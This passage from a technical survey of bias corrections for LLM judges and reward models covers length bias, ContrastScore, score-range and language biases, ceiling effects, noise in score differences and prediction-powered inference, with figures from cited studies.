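The high correlation with Chatbot Arena is compatible with the poor results for concise responses, because length varies for different reasons in the two tests. A model told to be concise leaves things out. Some models on AlpacaEval's leaderboard may have come to give longer responses because their developers were optimising for that test. Dubois and colleagues found that open models trained on preferences fell most in rank when length was controlled for, which fits this explanation. Removing the effect of length is more defensible when length has become a way to raise scores.

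*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) gives an example of length acting as a proxy for completeness. Six judges graded answers against a list of required points, and the typical rank correlation between length and score within a question was 0.60 to 0.74. But one model's answers, at about 520 characters, had an average score of 0.868, while another's, at about 230 characters, averaged 0.875. Subtracting the within-question effect of length would have penalised answers for covering more of the required points. The comparison between the two models is only limited evidence against a bonus for length, since such a bonus could have been hidden if the model with shorter answers was also the better one.

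A cue's value, like that of a base rate, also depends on how often it misleads. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that models judging answers about images favour the more informative answer. Their accuracy was above 65% when this preference pointed to the wrong answer 32% of the time, but fell to slightly above guessing when the researchers raised that share to 50%.

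*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* makes the opposite assumption about length, that average quality is the same at every length. It estimates the average reward of responses of similar length and subtracts it, which raised the RewardBench scores of 33 reward models by 3.1 points on average. The assumption therefore seems good enough for RewardBench, but it would be wrong for a set of questions that need long answers.

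### Testing a baseline for evidence

The simplest test is to choose answers by the baseline alone, as Holtzman and colleagues did. If the score is well above chance, as on ARO-Flickr, full subtraction will remove something that predicts the right answer. The evaluator then has to find out whether it is knowledge or a flaw in the test, for instance by checking whether a model can infer the missing question. A score near chance offers limited reassurance, because the prior may help on half the items and mislead on the rest.

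A benchmark can rule out this kind of evidence by design. If two questions share two options and each option is right once, a model that always prefers the same option scores 50%, so any accuracy above that must come from reading the questions. Winoground does this with images in place of questions. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) draws a contrast set from existing questions to test whether models rely on the options when they can also see the question. Three annotators found the set's wrong options more plausible than those from random pairings.

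For prompted judges, human ratings can show how much of the length effect is excessive. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) subtracts the human score from the judge's score and regresses the difference on length. In its simulated example, length correlates at 0.38 with human scores and 0.56 with the judge's, and each standard deviation of length raises the judge's score by 0.23 points more than the human score. Subtracting only this excess keeps the part of the length effect that human raters share, which setting the whole length term to zero would also remove.

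An evaluator without human ratings can edit the responses to test whether a judge's preference for length is only bias. *Judging the Judges* padded some responses with filler, which made them longer but no more complete, and cut others short, which made them less complete. Three judges preferred the padded response, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44, but they also chose the complete response over the shortened one 88% to 100% of the time, so both length and content affected their choices. A Claude judge preferred the unpadded response, with a bias score of −0.12, and chose the complete response over the shortened one 96% of the time. A length penalty suited to the other three judges would therefore make this one undervalue long responses.

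## Whether both scores carry the same bias

Subtracting a baseline cancels a bias only if both scores carry it equally, so a baseline that contains no evidence about quality can still correct a score badly. One way to match the bias is to score the same text with a closely related model, such as the reference model in DPO. Other methods use a smaller model from the same family, in the hope that it shares the larger model's biases but has less of its skill.

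### ContrastScore

*ContrastScore* (Wang, Larionov and colleagues, 2025) grades summaries and translations with a larger model, the expert, and a smaller one, the amateur. The idea comes from contrastive decoding, which generates text by favouring words to which the expert gives a much higher probability than the amateur does. Small models tend to give repetitive text a high probability, so a word that only the amateur rates as probable is suspect.

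The log-ratio of the two probabilities, the obvious choice of score, has two faults. First, it is zero whenever the models agree, whether both give a token a probability of 0.9 or both give it 0.1. Second, when the amateur's probability is close to zero, a tiny change in it changes the score a lot. Contrastive decoding avoids the first fault by considering only tokens to which the expert gives a high probability. An evaluator can't do that, because the text already exists and may contain unlikely tokens.

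Wang and colleagues therefore subtract the probabilities before taking the logarithm:

$$\text{ContrastScore} = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log \big|\, p^{\text{expert}}_t - \gamma\, p^{\text{amateur}}_t \,\big|$$

They set the weight $\gamma$ to 0.1. These are the scores for single tokens with some invented probabilities:

| Expert | Amateur | Expert's log-probability | Log-ratio | ContrastScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
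| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.11 | 0 | −0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0 | −2.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.11 | 1.10 | −0.14 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | −3.00 | −2.08 | −4.61 |
| 0.01 | 0.4 | −4.61 | −3.69 | −3.51 |

When the two models agree on a probability, ContrastScore is the expert's log-probability minus 0.105. Unlike the log-ratio, it therefore preserves the competence that the models share, but it also preserves their shared biases. If both models give "Tuvalu" a low probability because it is rare, the score still penalises it almost in full. The correction becomes large only when the amateur's probability approaches ten times the expert's.

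The last two rows show a side effect of the absolute value. The expert's probability falls from 0.05 to 0.01, yet the score rises because the scaled amateur probability now exceeds the expert's. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can reward the amateur's preference in this range, and that a weight of 1 would reward any disagreement.

One study compared scores from pairs of Qwen2.5 models (0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 models (1, 3 and 8 billion) with human ratings. On summaries, the correlation with human ratings was 7.0% higher for the 3B and 0.5B Qwen models together than for the 7B model alone, and 6.2% higher for the 3B and 1B Llama models together than for the 8B model. On translations, it was 7.1% higher for the 7B and 3B Qwen models together than for the 7B model alone. These gains are relative, so a 7% gain on a correlation of 0.30 would add about 0.02.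 Averaging the two models' probabilities sometimes lowered the correlation, which suggests that the gain doesn't come merely from using a second model.

ContrastScore also had a lower likelihood bias by the measure that Ohi and colleagues introduced. The formula keeps most of the expert's log-likelihood, so this improvement probably doesn't come from cancelling a bias that the models share. It may come from tokens to which the two models assign very different probabilities. The method also sharpens the expert's probabilities and flattens the amateur's before comparing them, which could by itself affect the ranking of texts. Wang and colleagues chose the weight in a pilot on Chinese-to-English translation, one of the language pairs in the main test.

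### Judges that favour the same number

Better evidence of a shared bias comes from prompted judges. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) asked judges to rate summaries of news articles on five-point scales that began at 0, 1, 2 or 3. On the scale from 2 to 6, the 3B and 8B Llama models mostly gave a 4, while the 3B and 7B Qwen models mostly gave a 2. On the scale from 0 to 4, the Qwen models leaned towards 2, although people most often chose 3. The 14B model leaned the same way, but less strongly.

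Fujinuma's correction gives the same prompt and summary to a smaller assistant model and subtracts its log-probability for each possible score $k$:

$$\log p_{\text{main}}(k) - \lambda \log p_{\text{assistant}}(k)$$

Asato and colleagues measured which numbers a judge tends to pick by asking it for a random number, which is a different task from scoring. Here both models do the same task with the same wording, so their biases toward particular numbers are more likely to match. The weight $\lambda$ is still necessary because larger models produce more extreme raw scores.

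These are the rank correlations with human ratings of coherence, with the 1B Llama model and the 3B Qwen model as assistants:

| Scale | Llama 8B | Corrected | Qwen 7B | Corrected | Qwen 14B | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.367 | 0.369 | 0.266 | 0.333 | 0.428 | 0.449 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.338 | 0.358 | 0.385 | 0.351 | 0.456 | 0.459 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.257 | 0.302 | 0.363 | 0.363 | 0.302 | 0.412 |
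| 3 to 7 | 0.372 | 0.378 | 0.363 | 0.344 | 0.350 | 0.411 |

For Qwen 14B, the correction helped most on the scales where the judge had done worst, which would be expected if the correction removes a preference for particular numbers. Qwen 7B improved on one scale, got worse on two and stayed level on the fourth, so Fujinuma's description of the method as robust across score ranges is too strong for that model.

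On their own, the assistants were almost useless as judges. Their correlation with human ratings, averaged over the four scales, was 0.012 for the 1B Llama model and −0.020 for the 3B Qwen model. This is close to the ideal case for subtraction, in which the baseline shares the main model's bias but has no information about quality.

On the scale from 0 to 4, however, the Qwen assistant had a correlation of −0.221, so it tended to give worse summaries higher scores. Subtracting such scores adds useful information even if the two models share no bias, which may explain some of Qwen 7B's large gain on that scale.

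### Skill that the two models share

A more capable assistant would create the opposite problem. Suppose a summary deserves a 4. The main model gives 4 a probability of 0.6 and 3 a probability of 0.2, while the assistant gives them 0.5 and 0.1. Both models correctly rate 4 as more likely than 3, but the ratio is five to one for the assistant and only three to one for the main model, so full subtraction picks 3. The corrected judge gets the right answer only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.68.

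Fujinuma's results weakly support this. Replacing the 1B Llama assistant with the 3B model, which was a slightly better judge, lowered the corrected 8B model's average correlation from 0.352 to 0.343. The difference is small, and which assistant did better depended on the quality being rated.

Related models share more than a bias toward certain numbers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) had five judges with public weights rate the same material and adjusted for how each judge used the scale. Judges from different families still disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family. A baseline closely related to the scoring model shares more of its bias, but also more of its correct judgments.

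The scores alone may not be enough to separate quality from bias. *OSCAR* (2026), which presents a method for correcting rankings made by AI judges, proves this for a design with two model families. If each family has one candidate and one judge, and both judges choose each candidate half the time, the candidates may be equally good and the judges unbiased. Alternatively, the first candidate may be better, with the first judge biased against its own family and the second towards its own, each by just enough to hide the difference. Both explanations predict the same verdicts. Adding a judge from a third family helps because neither candidate belongs to that family.

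### A bias that cancels in one comparison and not in another

Languages provide an unusually clear example of a shared bias. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four prompted judges and four explicit reward models the same prompts and responses in 23 languages, using professional translations. The prompted judges' average scores varied across languages by about half a point on a 1-to-5 scale. Hindi and Hebrew received some of the highest scores, and Italian, French and Spanish some of the lowest.

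If a judge compares two responses in Hindi, the bias raises both scores equally and doesn't affect the difference between them. Accuracy at picking the better response was therefore above 90% in many languages. But the bias doesn't cancel when a developer accepts every response above a fixed score, because this compares scores across languages. With one threshold for all languages, the share of responses that a reward model accepted differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages.

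One safety question asked why free speech leads to hate speech. A reward model correctly ranked the response that challenged this premise above the one that accepted it, in both English and Ukrainian. But it scored the worse response −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so only the Ukrainian version passed the threshold.

Subtracting each language's average would be the natural remedy, but it requires the developer to identify the language. Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi requests in English text, and a standard tool labelled 44% of them as English. Using the lower English threshold for those prompts raised acceptance from 50% to 75%.

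Correcting for the text's probability would not be enough either. Judges in this study tended to give higher scores to text they found less probable, the reverse of what Ohi and colleagues found within single tasks. After adjusting for that probability, the language itself still predicted the score.

The effect of a rating scale also varies with what the judge is rating. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores*, GPT-5-mini rated the same responses on a five-point scale and on a scale from 0 to 10. When both sets of scores were converted to a 0–100 range, the average on the longer scale was 4.1 points lower on Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended requests, but 0.3 points higher on MATH-500. A single correction for the scale would therefore fit one of these benchmarks badly. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found that changing only the scale moved scores by an average of about a tenth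 of the range and put roughly 20% of texts in a different category. Giving the judge a detailed rubric did not help.

The mismatch can also come almost entirely from the baseline's score. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compares raw code, which a program has reconstructed from compiled software, with versions that a language model has tidied up. A judge and a human rater ranked the code similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.77, and both preferred the tidied version in at least 18 of 20 pairs. But the improvement was 2.8 times as large in the judge's scores as in the human's. They mostly agreed about the tidied code but disagreed about how bad the raw code was. With only one human rater, we can't tell whose scores were more accurate, but at least one of them misjudged the raw code, which the rank correlation didn't reveal.

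### Ceilings and floors

A rating scale with a maximum can make equal biases look unequal. Suppose adding headings makes a judge want to give any response one extra point, and a developer adds headings to responses from two models. The judge can't record more than 5:

| | Rating without headings | Intended rating with headings | Recorded rating | Recorded gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
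| Second model | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 0.5 |

The recorded gains make headings appear to help the first model half a point more than the second, although the judge treats both models alike.

This kind of calculation, a difference between two differences, is common in tests of bias. An evaluator measures how much a feature changes each group's scores and subtracts one change from the other. The result is reliable only if the limits of the scale don't restrict either change.

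A judge can also create a floor by avoiding the lowest score. *CoMPASS* (2026) tests whether chatbots encourage parasocial behaviour, in which people treat a chatbot as if it returned their affection. It subtracts scores in control conversations from scores in conversations designed to draw out the behaviour. The second of its two judges rarely gave a 0, even to responses that the first judge considered free of the problem. The average control score was 0.289 with the first judge and 1.207 with the second.

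The two judges still ranked the chatbots almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But the differences shrank, especially where the control scores had been lowest. In one set of 24 comparisons, the number of negative effects rose from one to eight. With the second judge, both Claude models appeared to do better in the conversations designed to cause trouble than in the controls. *CoMPASS* therefore treats the ranking as its main result and the effect sizes as specific to the first judge.

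Survey researchers can partly correct for this with a Tobit model, which assumes that each rating reflects an underlying value without limits and treats a recorded 5 as "5 or more". *The As-If Machine* (2026) applies the model to people's attitudes after they had seen AI-written scenarios tailored to them. On a question about a research budget, where hardly anyone chose the maximum, the model changed the estimated effect only from 0.12 to 0.13. In a second study, the scenarios raised the share of people at the maximum by 7 to 11 percentage points, and the Tobit estimates were larger than the ordinary ones. However, the model has to assume a distribution for the underlying values, because nobody observes how far above 5 a rating would have gone.

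An evaluator can also estimate how the chance of each rating changes, instead of using averages. *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes* (2020) does this for ratings with three or more ordered categories. It points out that splitting the scale at a single cut-off, such as "4 or higher", captures only one of several possible effects.

Even without a hard limit, the size of a difference depends on the scale. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) compares a rise in accuracy from 17% to 62% on the easy part of a benchmark with a rise from 57% to 66% on real data. The first rise was larger on every scale the paper used, but the share of the benchmark gain that did not carry over to real data was 78.5% when measured in percentage points, 80.3% in log-odds and 60.0% as a reduction in errors.

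### A difference caused by the mix of cases

Subtracting one group's average score from another's removes the effect of case quality only if both groups contain the same cases. In part of *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) compared groups that contained different cases, then corrected the mistake. They had five models assess job applications, loan applications and reports of medical emergencies, changing only the person's name to suggest a different race or gender.

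Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions for some of the job applications in their study. The rewording seemed to turn a slight advantage for Black applicants into a penalty of 0.32 points, but in that subset the two groups' names were on different applications. Those with Black names averaged 2.96 at baseline, against 3.39 for the comparison group. When the researchers used only applications that both groups shared, the effect of the rewording was −0.01. They then reassigned the applications so that each appeared equally often with each group, and the effect stayed within 0.01 of zero.

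In any comparison of judges' scores, a baseline averaged over all questions will correct a model's scores by the wrong amount if that model's responses come mostly from hard questions. This can happen even if the judge has no bias.

### Scoring rules that disagree

Two plausible corrections can give different answers. In *Consistency Without Alignment*, seven models play a signalling game based on a board game. Each model is given a hidden pair of objects, such as a grapefruit and a tap, and must choose the phrase from a fixed list that would best help another player identify them. PMI picked the same phrase as raw log-likelihood only 58.0% of the time, and the same phrase as log-likelihood per token only 63.4% of the time.

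The disagreement affected what the study could conclude about particular models. The study rated each choice from 0 to 1 by how well the phrase singled out the right pair, using human ratings of the objects. Random choice would score 0.459. OLMo-2-7B scored 0.472 under PMI, which is indistinguishable from guessing. It scored 0.598 under raw scoring and 0.601 per token, both clearly better than guessing. Qwen3-8B did slightly better under PMI than under the other two rules. PMI gave lower scores than both alternatives for five of the seven models, so the choice of rule changes how well language models appear to play the game.

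The study also had to replace its first baseline, a neutral prompt that left out both the hidden pair of objects and the list of phrases. A model's preference among phrases depends on whether the prompt includes the list and how long the list is, so that baseline measured a different bias from the one in the real prompt. The new baseline prompt kept the list and left out only the objects.

### Noise in a difference

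Each score contains random error as well as bias, and subtraction doesn't cancel independent errors. If the original score and the baseline have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the corrected score is

$$\sigma_1^2 + \lambda^2 \sigma_0^2 - 2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0$$

If both scores have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the baseline is subtracted in full, the corrected score has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores. The corrected score varies more than either original when the correlation is below 0.5. With no correlation, its standard deviation is 41% larger than $\sigma$. Subtracting half the baseline instead reduces that increase to 12%.

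A high correlation between the scores makes their difference smaller but not necessarily more informative. Suppose each score has a variance of 1, with 0.8 from real differences between texts and 0.2 from noise, and the scores have a correlation of 0.7. Their difference then has a variance of 0.6. Noise from the two scores contributes 0.4 of this, so only a third of the variance reflects real differences between texts, compared with four fifths in each original score. Subtraction is worthwhile here only if most of what it removed was bias. This may partly explain why Qian and colleagues found PMI scores so unsteady during training.

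Some of the noise comes from the computer's arithmetic. *Consistency Without Alignment* found that, at the numerical precision it used, changing the batch size could shift a summed log-probability by about 0.24. If the two scores in a PMI calculation shifted by that much in opposite directions, the PMI would be off by 0.48. The study's main analysis avoided this problem by scoring one text at a time.

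Noise is a larger problem for judges' ratings. *Ask Which, Not How Good* estimated that the smallest difference several benchmarks could reliably detect ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The median improvement in the published work it surveyed was only 0.28 points. Adding judges helped more than adding questions. Two judges with 30 questions were as reliable as one judge with 77.

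### Checking a correction

Because so many choices can change the result, an evaluator can start by varying the baseline and its weight. If a model stays ahead with "N/A", an empty prompt and a smaller model as baselines, and with weights of 0.5 and 1, its lead doesn't depend on one particular match between the two scores' biases. For judges, *Change the Number, Change the Answer* similarly recommends repeating the main analysis on at least one other rating scale. Agreement between baselines doesn't rule out bias, since they may all miss the same one.

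A more direct check compares inputs that differ only in the suspected confound. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight judges score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note reporting an earlier score. They drew the earlier score at random from below the pass mark of 4, so it contained no information about the text. The note lowered the average score by 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and only 0.01 for Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over the judges, it lowered scores by 0.05 for code reviews and 0.34 for factual answers. A correction measured on code reviews would leave most of the bias in factual answers uncorrected.

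Such pairs must differ in only one thing. Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested a note that only called the text a revision, but the note with the earlier score also included an attempt number. As they point out, comparing the two notes therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the score.

An evaluator can also test the method by adding a bias of known size and checking whether the method detects it. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to their rankings. They estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the uncertainty range for the smaller estimate included zero. The method could detect large biases but might miss small ones, so a result near zero does not rule out a small bias.

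These checks can't show whether the corrected score measures what people care about, so the evaluator also needs human labels. Adding more AI judges is a poor substitute, since averaging preserves any bias they have in common. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI judges' ratings of how wordy a response was correlated with its length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters.

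People need to label only a sample. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's average over all $N$ responses and subtracts its average error on the $n$ responses that people have also rated:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \big(J_j - H_j\big)$$

where $J$ is the judge's score and $H$ is the human one. This is subtraction again, but with a measured error in place of an assumed one. Suppose a judge gives one model an average of 4.2 and another 3.9, and the labelled samples show that it overrates the first by 0.5 and the second by 0.1. The corrected averages are 3.7 and 3.8, so the second model is ahead.

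*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulated judges whose bias differed between two equally good groups. On a seven-point scale, the false positive rate of ordinary tests reached 92% to 95% in the worst conditions. With the correction, the rate averaged 4.7% over all the simulations, close to the intended 5%. The human ratings used in the correction add noise, particularly when the sample is small, and the sample has to cover both groups because the judge's error may differ between the two models' responses.
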